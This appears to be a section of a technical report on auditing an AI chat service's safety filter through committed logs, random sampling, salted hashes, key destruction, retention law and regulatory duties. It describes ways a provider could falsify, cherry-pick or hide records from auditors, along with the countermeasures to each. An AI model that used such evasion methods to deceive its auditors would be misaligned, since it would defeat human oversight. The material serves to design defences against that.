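Proofs and reruns check one record at a time, and someone still has to judge whether each blocked request or output was harmful. If a reviewer needed three minutes per record, reading all of the example service's 200,000 blocks would take 10,000 hours. An auditor can draw conclusions about all of them from a random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand, as long as the company can't influence which records the auditor sees.

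### Commit first, draw afterwards

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a procedure called NoCherry to prevent cherry-picking. Their main example is a private set of test questions for AI models, but the same steps would work for records of blocks:

1. The company commits to every record from the month.
2. A public source then produces a random value that nobody could have predicted.
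3. Anyone can calculate from this value and the commitment which records make up the sample.
4. The company opens those records by handing over their contents and the random numbers that went into the commitments.
5. The auditor checks each record.

In the last step, the auditor confirms that the prompt and output match the commitment and judges whether they were harmful. The auditor can confirm the filter's result with a rerun, a proof or an attestation. The auditor also looks for any evidence that the output was delivered, preferably in records that the company doesn't control.

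The order matters because a company that knew the sample in advance would need only 400 flawless records and could invent the other 199,600.

The random value also has to come from outside the company. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking AI models that run on many people's computers, chooses the sample using a hash of all the participants' published roots together. A single company would be hashing only its own root, so it could calculate the result before publishing. It could keep changing the random number in one record until the resulting sample missed all the false records. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, this would take 20 attempts on average, which a computer could make in moments.

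NoCherry instead uses drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. The company has between two and five seconds to register its commitment with several independent servers before drand publishes the value that determines the sample. Each server signs a receipt with the commitment's arrival time, so the company could backdate the commitment only if every server whose receipt the auditor requires were dishonest.

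A company could still register many versions of its records and show the auditor only the version whose random sample contains the fewest bad records. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 1,000 records, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100. A single sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten bad records, but if the company secretly draws five samples, the chance that at least one misses all ten rises to 88%.

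The company could abandon an unfavorable draw, blame a server for failing to respond, and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor gives the audit a name in advance, such as "blocks, November 2026", and the servers accept only one commitment under that name. After the draw, the auditor queries the servers directly to see what the company registered.

### Records the company does not open

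The company may say it has lost some of the sampled records. Karamuk and colleagues count every unopened record as failed. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US overseer of public company auditors (PCAOB), ordinarily calls for the same when auditors test whether a company followed its own controls.

Suppose the auditor samples 400 blocks and finds that 340 involved harmful material and 45 did not, while the company can't open the other 15. If the auditor leaves those 15 out, the share of blocks that involved harmful material is 340/385, or 88.3%. If the auditor counts them as failures, it is 340/400, or 85%. Under the first method, a company could raise its score by deleting unfavorable records after the draw. The second method penalizes a company that lost records by accident, but it gives the company a reason to keep backups.

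### How many records to check

The reasoning is the same as for test prompts. If a share *p* of the records is false, *n* independent draws all produce genuine records with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 200 of the example service's 200,000 blocks are false, *p* is 0.001, and a 95% chance of catching one requires

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 records

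This formula allows the auditor to draw the same record twice. In practice, the auditor would set each record aside after checking it, which makes the search slightly more efficient. With *N* records, *K* of them false, the first draw is genuine with probability (*N* − *K*)/*N*. If it is, the second is genuine with probability (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

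1 − (*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

*ReplayAudit* (2026) uses this formula for sealed records of AI training, and requires that the random draw come after the sealing. A simpler approximation follows from looking at the false records instead. Each has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so all *K* stay out with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ. Setting this to 5% gives

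*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*K*))

For the example service's 200,000 blocks, the auditor would need these samples:

| False records | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 300 |
| 200 | about 2,970 |
| 20 | about 27,800 |
| 1 | 190,000 |

A modest sample will therefore usually expose widespread fraud but can easily miss a few bad records. In an extreme case from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's calculations, checking three of a calculation's 161 parts catches a single false part only 1.863% of the time.

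As with challenges to a network tap, the chance of finding a false record depends on the sample size and the share of records that are false, and very little on the total number of records. If a sample of 400 contains no false records, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the share of false records, at 95% confidence. There could still be as many as 1,500 false blocks among the 200,000.

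Small samples can deter fraud if the penalty is large enough. Karamuk and colleagues consider a company that gains *G* if a false record escapes and loses *R* if the auditor catches it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating doesn't pay on average when

*R*/*G* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*

At a sampling rate of 10%, the penalty for a single false record has to be at least nine times the gain to deter falsification. If 2,970 of 200,000 records are sampled, each has about a 1.5% chance of selection, so the penalty would have to be about 66 times the gain.

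### Estimating how many blocks were justified

The same sample can also provide an estimate of how many blocks involved harmful material. If 340 of 400 did, the rate and its 95% margin of error are

0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/400) = 0.85 ± 0.035

Applying this rate to all 200,000 blocks gives an estimate of about 170,000 justified blocks, plus or minus 7,000. An auditor could therefore confirm a claim that at least 150,000 blocks were justified, but not a claim of exactly 172,000.

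The estimate covers both the 140,000 requests that the service blocked before the model produced anything harmful and the 60,000 outputs that the filter withheld. For the blocked requests, the reviewer can judge only the request. To state how many harmful outputs the filter stopped, the auditor needs a separate estimate from the withheld outputs. The sample of 400 would contain only about 120 of these, so the margin of error would roughly double.

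### Taking more records from dangerous categories

Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 blocks concern biological weapons. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about four of them, far too few to judge how well the filter handles the most dangerous requests. The auditor can instead draw 200 records from this category and 200 from the remaining 198,000.

The two results then have to count in proportion to the size of each group. If 190 of the 200 weapons blocks were justified (95%) and 168 of the other 200 (84%), the estimate is

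2,000 × 0.95 + 198,000 × 0.84 ≈ 168,000 justified blocks

Adding the two samples together would give 358 out of 400, or an estimate of 179,000, which is misleading because the weapons category makes up half the sample but only 1% of the blocks. The auditor now knows the rate for weapons requests to within about three percentage points, but the margin of error for all blocks has grown from 3.5 points to 5.

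The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they are unwilling to accept the uncertainty of a sample. An auditor could feasibly do this for 2,000 weapons blocks. But the company usually assigns the categories, so it could move doubtful records into a category that the auditor samples lightly. The company should therefore commit to each record's category along with the rest of the record, and the auditor should check the general sample for mislabelled records.

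### When reviewers disagree about harm

These margins of error are valid only if reviewers can tell whether something is harmful, but reviewers often disagree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labeled the same pairs of prompts and responses. The first person labeled 161 pairs as harmful, the second 103 and the model 163. An audit that relied on the first person would have reported 56% more harmful pairs than one that relied on the second.

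How much reviewers disagree depends on the subject. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared how three human reviewers and three language models judged the intent of the same conversations. For non-violent crime, the human reviewers were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. For harassment, the figures were 43 and 38.

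Language models don't always agree either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples from a widely used dataset. Even if models agreed more often, they could make the same mistakes. An auditor who used a model similar to the company's filter might repeat the filter's errors and conclude that it had worked well.

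A larger sample doesn't resolve disagreement between reviewers about what counts as harmful. If one reviewer considers 340 of 400 blocks justified and another considers 300 justified, their estimates differ by 20,000 blocks, almost three times the margin of error of 7,000. The auditor should publish both estimates and set a detailed definition of harm before drawing the sample, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. It would also help to mix blocked and answered requests and not tell reviewers which ones the filter blocked, since they might otherwise assume that anything blocked was harmful.

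### Why a sample of blocks cannot reveal a release

If an employee emailed 50 of the 60,000 withheld outputs to the users who had requested them, an auditor could open all 60,000 records and find nothing wrong, because the records would not show the emails.

Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem. The PCAOB warns that sampling the items in a company's accounts can't reveal items that the company left out. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales should instead sample shipping documents, because each shipment should have a matching sale in the accounts.

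For a chat service, the closest equivalent to shipping documents is an independent record of the outputs delivered to users, such as hashes from a network tap. The auditor should draw a second sample from that record, check that each sampled output has an entry in the log, and have reviewers look for harmful content that the filter missed.

This second sample could expose the 30,000 unlogged images but is much less likely to catch a small leak. Even if the 50 emailed outputs had passed through the tap, the auditor would need to draw about 570,000 of the month's 9,780,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Comparing every withheld output with all the recorded traffic would work better, but it would miss any text that the employee had reworded or sent from another building.

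### Paper ballots as an independent record

Many US states check their election results with random samples. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won, and otherwise count every ballot by hand. *MERGE* (2024) defines the risk limit *α* so that, if the announced result is wrong, the audit leads to a full hand count with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the risk limit at 5% for statewide contests when officials compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each.

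Colorado also commits to its records before drawing a sample. By the tenth day after an election, counties using this method must upload a hashed list of their ballots. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) says that on the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits, which determines the sample. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported that Georgia used 20 such dice in November 2026 to begin audits in a record 20 counties.

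In an election audit, rolling dice only makes the choice of ballots fair. The audit also depends on voters marking paper ballots before a machine counts them, which lets auditors compare the machine's count with evidence the machine didn't produce. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) calls a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" without strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate. An AI company's records of prompts, filter scores and withheld outputs all come from its own systems, so auditors have no independent evidence to compare a sample with unless someone outside the company also keeps records.

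Bañuelos and Stark also deal with ballots that are missing from the official list. Auditors don't need to know how many are missing if they have an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, for instance from the signatures of people who voted. They draw numbers up to that limit, and if a number leads to a ballot they can't find, they count it in the way most damaging to the announced result. Surprisingly, the proof shows that they only need to do this for the missing ballots they draw, rather than assume that every missing ballot was a vote for the loser.

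An auditor could adapt this to a chat service. Suppose the example service's log ends at entry 10,000,000, but outside evidence shows that the service received at most 10,030,000 requests. The auditor would draw numbers up to 10,030,000 and count any above 10,000,000 as a failure. A sample of 1,000 would contain about three such failures on average. This wouldn't show what happened to the missing requests, but the company could no longer improve its result by leaving them out of the log.

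Election audits have an easier task in one respect, because they only have to confirm who won. A few miscounted ballots don't matter when the margin is wide, but a single release disproves a claim that no harmful output ever got out.

### Companies that shape what auditors see

A company can prepare for an audit if it can predict what the auditors will look at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites the example of Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted what it found. A former Meta fraud investigator complained that the library had become a way for the company to give itself a good grade (Reuters, reprinted in Carrier Management,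 2025). Meta replied that the practice was not misleading, because it also removed the ads from its platforms.

Godinot and colleagues study this problem in fairness audits, where an auditor checks whether a model gives favourable decisions to two groups equally often. If the auditor asks 200 questions about each group, the company can conceal one percentage point of excess unfairness by changing just two answers. Because the company knows which questions belong to the audit, it can leave its real system unchanged.

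The proposed solution is to hide the questions in a larger set. The company answers the whole set and commits to its answers. The auditor then fetches some of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. To be reasonably sure of passing, a dishonest company would have to falsify answers throughout the set. The auditor also includes some questions for which it already knows the model's genuine answers, and these can expose the falsification.

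For a dataset about criminal defendants, Godinot and colleagues calculated that a company trying to hide half of a racial disparity would have to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the auditor's chance of noticing rose from 67.9% to 90.0%. The method was far less effective for a collection of hateful posts in which one group made up only 8% of the data, where the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

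The commitment already prevents the company from changing its answers about records of blocks. Private retrieval could still be useful because it would hide which records the auditor had chosen, so the company couldn't selectively lose the bad ones.

Other research covers auditors who can only query the system. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if the company provides a single interface for audits, the auditor can't detect manipulated answers as long as they meet the fairness threshold. It proposes comparing the answers with a second source of data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests that auditors keep some of their knowledge secret. A company trying to look fair would change as few answers as possible, but it may still give suspicious ones because it doesn't know what the auditor expects.

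*IMMACULATE* (2026) prevents the company from recognising the auditor until after it has answered. The auditor sends a question as an ordinary user, receives an answer together with a commitment to some of the model's internal values, and then reveals its identity and demands a proof. A tester whose prompt the example service had blocked could likewise get a signed receipt first and then ask the company to open that record.

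A company can also mislead an auditor without falsifying anything. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers developers who train many models and submit the one that looks best. An auditor with the code and training data would find nothing wrong, because the chosen model is genuine. The paper proposes making developers register in advance how they will choose a model. An AI company could similarly offer records from its best month, or from the product with the strictest filter, so the audit plan should fix the period, the products and the sample size before the company knows the results.

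The company may try to influence the plan itself. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) lists lobbying over thresholds among six ways to undermine a safety audit. It focuses mainly on platforms that replace harmful content with an equivalent version that scores better, and it proposes a measure that gives no credit for such swaps. For a chat service, that would mean judging all the wordings of a dangerous request together, so the company couldn't get a good score by blocking the obvious wording and answering the others.

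## Keeping withheld content as evidence

An auditor judging a random sample of blocks needs the actual prompts and outputs, because the auditor can't tell from a hash whether the text was a recipe for nerve gas or a question about pesticides.

If the example service kept the full content of its 200,000 blocks, an auditor could judge any of them, but anyone who stole the records could read them too. At ten kilobytes each, the records would take up two gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. They would include users' medical questions and sexual fantasies, photos of people who had never used the service, and the most dangerous text the model wrote. Some of the images might be illegal to possess.

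### Guessing a prompt from its hash

In Kamimura's draft, the log stores a plain SHA-256 hash of each prompt, so anyone who can read the log can guess a prompt, hash it and look for a match. A fast graphics card computes about 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. Combining 1,000 ways of asking for a nude picture with 10 million names gives 10 billion possible prompts, which the card could hash in half a second. Any matches would show which of these prompts users had sent, and when.

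The draft's optional pseudonym may not hide the user's identity. If the company creates it by hashing a ten-digit phone number, the same card can try every possible number in another half second. Long, unusual prompts are much harder to guess, but a prompt copied from a published jailbreak is easy to guess even if it is long.

Kamimura suggests limiting both queries to the log and how long the company keeps the records. Neither measure helps once somebody has a copy of the log, because they can then do the guessing on their own computer. An auditor needs such a copy to match every request to its outcome.

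A better defence is the long random number used in commitments, which cryptographers call a salt. If the salt has 256 bits, an attacker has to guess the right one out of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, as well as the prompt. This only works if the salt is secret. Websites often store password salts next to the hashes, which forces an attacker to guess each password separately but doesn't prevent the guessing.

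Each record also needs its own salt. With a single salt for the whole log, identical prompts would have identical hashes, and a leak of that salt would expose every record to guessing. Salts for 10,000,000 records take up only 320 megabytes. The company could avoid storing them by computing each salt from one master key and the record's number, but then it couldn't destroy one record's salt without affecting the others.

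Salting makes it harder for victims to search the log. A woman who suspected that someone had uploaded her photo to an image generator could hash her own copy of the file and look for it in a log of plain hashes, but she would need the company's help if the hashes were salted.

### Who holds the content

The log can hold salted commitments while the content itself stays somewhere else. The choice of where affects both the audit and the damage from a leak:

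| Design | What an auditor can check | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hashes, no content | Totals, times and any logged categories; whether a known text matches an entry | Short or predictable prompts |
| Salted commitments, with readable content at the company | Also whether sampled content is original and harmful | All the content, if the company's store leaks |
| Salted commitments, with encrypted content and one key per record | The same, until the company destroys the key | Nothing readable, unless the keys leak too |
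| Salted commitments, with content at an outside custodian | The same, even if the company loses its copy | All the content if the custodian can read it; otherwise nothing readable |

If the company encrypts the content, it should still commit to the readable version. With AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, someone can carefully construct an encrypted file that opens as one picture with one key and a different picture with another. A company that had committed only to the encrypted file could choose later which picture to show the auditor.

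The main advantage of a custodian is that the company can't get rid of a record and claim it was lost. The custodian doesn't need to read the records. The company could encrypt the content and split the key into three shares, any two of which rebuild it. The company, the custodian and the auditor would each hold one share. A thief who stole one share couldn't read the content, and no single party could stop an audit by losing its share. The company would also have to delete its own readable copy, and it can't prove that it has.

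Two AI companies already use their business customers as custodians, though to detect misuse rather than to prove that outputs were blocked. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse across many sessions and sends warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents a similar system, Private Safety Processing.

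The AI company can't secretly edit a copy in the customer's cloud, so an auditor could compare that copy with the company's log. But this works poorly for withheld outputs. If the filter stopped a piece of malware and the system then saved it in the customer's account, the customer could read it, so saving it would release what the filter had blocked. Neither announcement mentions withheld outputs.

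### Deleting content by destroying keys

A company can't remove an entry from an append-only log without changing the root, but it can destroy both the key that decrypts the entry's content and the salt used in its commitment. Nobody can then decrypt the text or test guesses against the commitment, though both remain in the log. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. Kamimura recommends that systems support it for data about users' identities, but it would work just as well for prompts and outputs.

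After the decryption key is gone, an auditor can still count the record and confirm that it hasn't changed. The auditor may learn that request 4417 ended in a block with a risk score of 0.94, but can't read the text to check whether it was dangerous.

If the company destroys the key but keeps the salt, it can still recognise an exact copy of the text. When someone finds a suspicious document online, the company can hash it with each stored salt and look for a match. But the company, or anyone who steals the salts, can still use the same method to test guesses at short prompts.

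A company could destroy the keys to embarrassing records and blame its privacy policy. Counting every record the auditor can't open as a failure removes that incentive, but it also penalises a company that honours users' requests to delete their chats. The company can reduce this conflict by logging the date and reason for each destruction, and by suspending deletion of sampled records as soon as they are drawn. The auditor can then report a range. Suppose the keys to eight of 400 sampled records are gone because users deleted their chats, and reviewers find that 333 of the other 392 blocks were justified. The share of justified blocks in the sample is then between 333/400 (83.3%) and 341/400 (85.3%).

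The range is narrow only because few keys are missing. If the company destroys every key after 30 days and the auditor arrives after three months, the auditor can't open any of the records.

It is therefore better to draw the sample early, keep the chosen records and destroy the keys to the rest. The example service would then keep 400 records for the audit instead of 200,000. A monthly draw would be slightly too late for a 30-day limit, because a request from 1 November is already 30 days old on 1 December. Drawing 13 or 14 records a day would avoid this if the company published a root each day before the draw. However, nobody could investigate an unsampled block after its key was destroyed.

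The auditor also has to trust that the company kept no copy of the keys. Special hardware can make stored keys hard to extract, but it can't show that no one copied the text before the company encrypted it.

### What the Kamimura draft would leave behind

Kamimura's draft says the original prompt "MUST NOT be stored". The phrase appears in the definition of the prompt's hash, and the draft later explains that the aim is to keep the log from becoming a repository of harmful content. The ban is sensible if it covers only the log. But if it covers the whole company, nobody could recover the prompt behind a hash, so an auditor could count refusals but not judge them. A chat service also couldn't show users their own past conversations. The draft should say that the company may keep prompts outside the log, under separate controls.

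Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months for voluntary transparency, at least two years for companies with legal duties to keep records, and at least five years for the most demanding deployments. These periods do not apply to the content itself. They conflict with the draft's advice to limit retention as a defence against guessing, since the most accountable companies would keep guessable hashes longest.

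Salted commitments would remove most of the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting users' privacy. A company could keep its records for five years but destroy nearly all the keys and salts after a few weeks. Regulators could still check old totals, although the times, categories and pseudonyms in the records would reveal something about users.

### Personal conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits companies to the personal data they need for their purpose (data minimisation) and lets them keep data that identify people only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so each company has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

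Checking a safety filter is a reasonable purpose for keeping data, but keeping all 10,000,000 conversations would be hard to justify when the 200,000 blocks, or a sample of 400, would be enough. A voluntary audit is also a weaker reason to keep data than a legal duty. When a user asks for erasure, a company may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

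The GDPR still applies after a company replaces names with pseudonyms, as long as the company can link the data to a person. Stricter rules apply to information about health, sex life and political opinions, all of which are likely to appear in blocked conversations. Conversations blocked by mistake can be among the most sensitive, for example when a self-harm filter stops someone from describing their own crisis. An auditor needs to see those conversations to find out how often the filter is wrong.

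#### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case has shown that a court can stop a company from deleting conversations it holds. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The software developer Simon Willison noted that this included temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

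OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. OpenAI stored the logs separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to open them. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise. It also did not affect API customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and outputs.

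The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing preservation duty as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the requests came from.

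The newspapers also won an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had offered to search them itself and hand over the relevant ones, but Wang insisted on the full set, and a district judge upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Wang thought removing identifying details and restricting access under a protective order addressed the privacy objection. In March 2026, she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million outputs that predated its filter against reproducing protected articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

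In July, the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

A company that stores blocked conversations for a safety audit should expect others to demand them for other purposes. Promising to destroy the keys after 30 days would not protect users, because a court can order the company to keep the keys.

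#### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Current retention terms differ by product and by whether a classifier has flagged the conversation. The table draws on OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's privacy pages for consumers and businesses, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The row on deleted chats comes from OpenAI's 2025 statement about the lawsuit.

| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
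|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Abuse logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention | No prompts or responses, with an exception for suspected child abuse images | – |
| ChatGPT, chats the user deletes | The chat | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude, conversations flagged as violations | Prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years |
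| Claude, conversations flagged as violations | Classifier scores | Up to 7 years |
| Claude, consumers who allow training | Chats | 5 years |

All of these terms have exceptions, such as when the law requires longer storage. Anthropic's terms for flagged conversations would suit an audit best, since the company may keep the text for two years. For up to five years after that, it may still have the classifier's score but not the text.

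Under a zero-retention contract, the AI company stores no content that it could later reveal as evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped honouring these contracts for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping all prompts and outputs for these models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that it made the change because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works, are visible only across many requests.

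After many customers in regulated industries objected, Anthropic developed the system that stores the data in customers' own clouds. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by late November. OpenAI kept its zero-retention option but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models. It may then retain whatever its classifiers flag and let staff read it. An auditor checking blocked outputs would want those records, although OpenAI collects them to investigate customers.

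### Images of child sexual abuse

Possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime, so an auditor can't take copies away, and a company can't build an archive of the ones it withheld for audits. The US definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child.

US law does require companies to keep some of these images. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The provider must then store the reported content securely for a year and limit access to staff who need it. The period was 90 days until Congress passed the REPORT Act in 2024. A provider may keep the material longer to help combat child exploitation. The law doesn't require providers to search for such material.

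This duty overrides zero-retention contracts. OpenAI scans images that API customers upload and keeps any that its classifier flags for manual review, regardless of the customer's contract.

UK law gives a defence to people who have a legitimate reason to possess a child sexual abuse image. An agreement between police and prosecutors covers analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove these images from the internet. Verifying a company's statistics may not count as a legitimate reason, so an auditor would need legal advice before relying on this defence. The new UK defence for authorised testers concerns testing AI systems, and an auditor would need to check whether it also covers examining stored outputs.

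An auditor could instead check whether the company reported what it says it withheld. The company would put its NCMEC report number in the log next to the commitment. NCMEC or the police, who can lawfully hold the image, could hash it with the salt and tell the auditor whether the result matched the commitment. They could also confirm that the image showed what the company claimed. Neither is obliged to do this for an auditor, so the check would require their agreement or a new law.

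NCMEC also publishes how many reports each company files a year. If the example service claimed it had withheld 5,000 such images but had filed 200 reports, it would have to explain the gap. The gap could have innocent causes, such as false alarms, drawings that fall outside the reporting duty, or several images in one report.

### Dangerous instructions

Possessing text about explosives or pathogens is more often legal, but limits still apply. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Under US export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen can count as an export, which could restrict who may review a sample.

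A leak is the greater concern. Many of the example service's 2,000 blocks about biological weapons would involve harmless content, but the withheld outputs among them would be a collection of the model's most dangerous answers, sorted by subject.

The company might avoid storing these answers by keeping only the prompt, the random seed and a commitment to the output. An auditor could then regenerate the text. Rounding differences make ordinary models too unreliable for this, but an exact whole-number model such as Solberg's would reproduce the text if the company kept the old weights.

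If the company stores the outputs, it can restrict who sees them. Anthropic says its employees can't read the conversations it keeps under the 30-day rule unless its systems flag them for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. It says a small group of approved reviewers then uses software that prevents copying, exporting and downloading, and that every access goes into a log the reviewers can't change. An outside auditor could test these claims by asking Anthropic to publish the log's roots and checking that the auditor's own visits appear in the log.

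### Inspecting content without copying it

Auditors can read the sampled records in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection, and leave with only their judgements. At three minutes a record, two people splitting 400 records could finish in about a day and a half.

The auditor should bring a computer into the room that both displays the text and computes its hash. A machine supplied by the company, or by anyone it controls, could show the reviewer a piece of malware while hashing the harmless text that the company had really committed to, and the check would still succeed. The company can wipe or keep the auditor's machine afterwards so that no content leaves on it, but it can't stop reviewers from remembering what they read. That risk is small for a long conversation but real for a short, dangerous set of instructions.

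A program can examine far more records than people can, and it doesn't have to show them to anyone. It would run in an attested environment, check each record against its commitment, use a classifier to judge the content, and return only totals. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing shows that a company can work with such limited results. When the system detects misuse, OpenAI learns the category and severity, but its staff can't read the conversation.

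Even totals can reveal individual records. Someone who could ask for the number of harmful blocks among 1,000 records, and then among 999 of them, would learn the result for the missing one. The program should therefore answer only questions agreed in advance and add a small random error to each total. With a standard method called the Laplace mechanism, the chance that the error exceeds *t* is

e^(−*t*/*b*)

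where *b* sets the strength of the protection. If *b* is 10, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published total by at most about 10.5%, and the error stays below 30 in 95% of cases. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 170,000. A user with ten blocked requests would need ten times as much noise for the same protection, which would still be an error of only about 300.

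The classifier's own mistakes are more serious. Suppose the program classes 80% of the 200,000 blocks as harmful, and a smaller sample that people have read shows that it recognises 90% of harmful records and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If *p* is the true share, then

0.80 = 0.90*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

*p* = 0.70/0.80 = 87.5%

The corrected estimate is 175,000 harmful blocks instead of 160,000. The correction works only if people have read enough records to measure the program's error rates, so the program reduces human reading without replacing it.

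Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Appeals are especially awkward in an audit. If the program classes a block as unjustified and the company disagrees, someone has to read the record to settle the dispute. OpenAI lets its customers decide whether to share the content in such cases, but a company under audit would share only the records that helped it if given that choice.

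Human reviewers must be vetted, sign confidentiality agreements and see only the records their task requires. Some content will be off limits even to them. Anthropic's customers told the company that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and non-public financial information, and that they wanted their own trained staff to review this material. If a filter wrongly blocked a law firm's question about a client, the auditor might have to accept the judgement of the firm's own lawyers, who know the rules but may also want a less strict filter.

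## What regulators can demand and who could audit

None of the main AI and online-safety laws in the EU, the UK, California or New York requires a company to log every output it blocks, prove that the log is complete or let an outsider audit it. Regulators can often demand the records a company has, and some can order it to stop deleting them, but they can't obtain records the company never made.

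| Law | Who is covered | What the company must keep | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging duties (from December 2027) | Providers and users of "high-risk" systems | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Authorities can ask for the logs |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it | Documents on tests and safeguards, for ten years | Independent evaluators test the model |
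| EU Digital Services Act, strictest duties | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Documents behind yearly risk assessments, for three years | Auditors report yearly; approved researchers can request data |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services and pornography services | Written records of risk assessments and safety measures | Ofcom can demand data and watch tests |
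| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | Uncensored copies of published safety documents, for five years | The public can read the published versions |

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They do not normally cover a general chatbot or image generator unless its provider offers it for such a purpose.

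The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the time of each use and the input data that produced a match, but they need not include data that produced no match. A chat service under a similar rule would have to keep the requests that set off its filter but could discard the ones that got past it.

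Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Neither article requires hashes, outside copies or any other protection against later changes.

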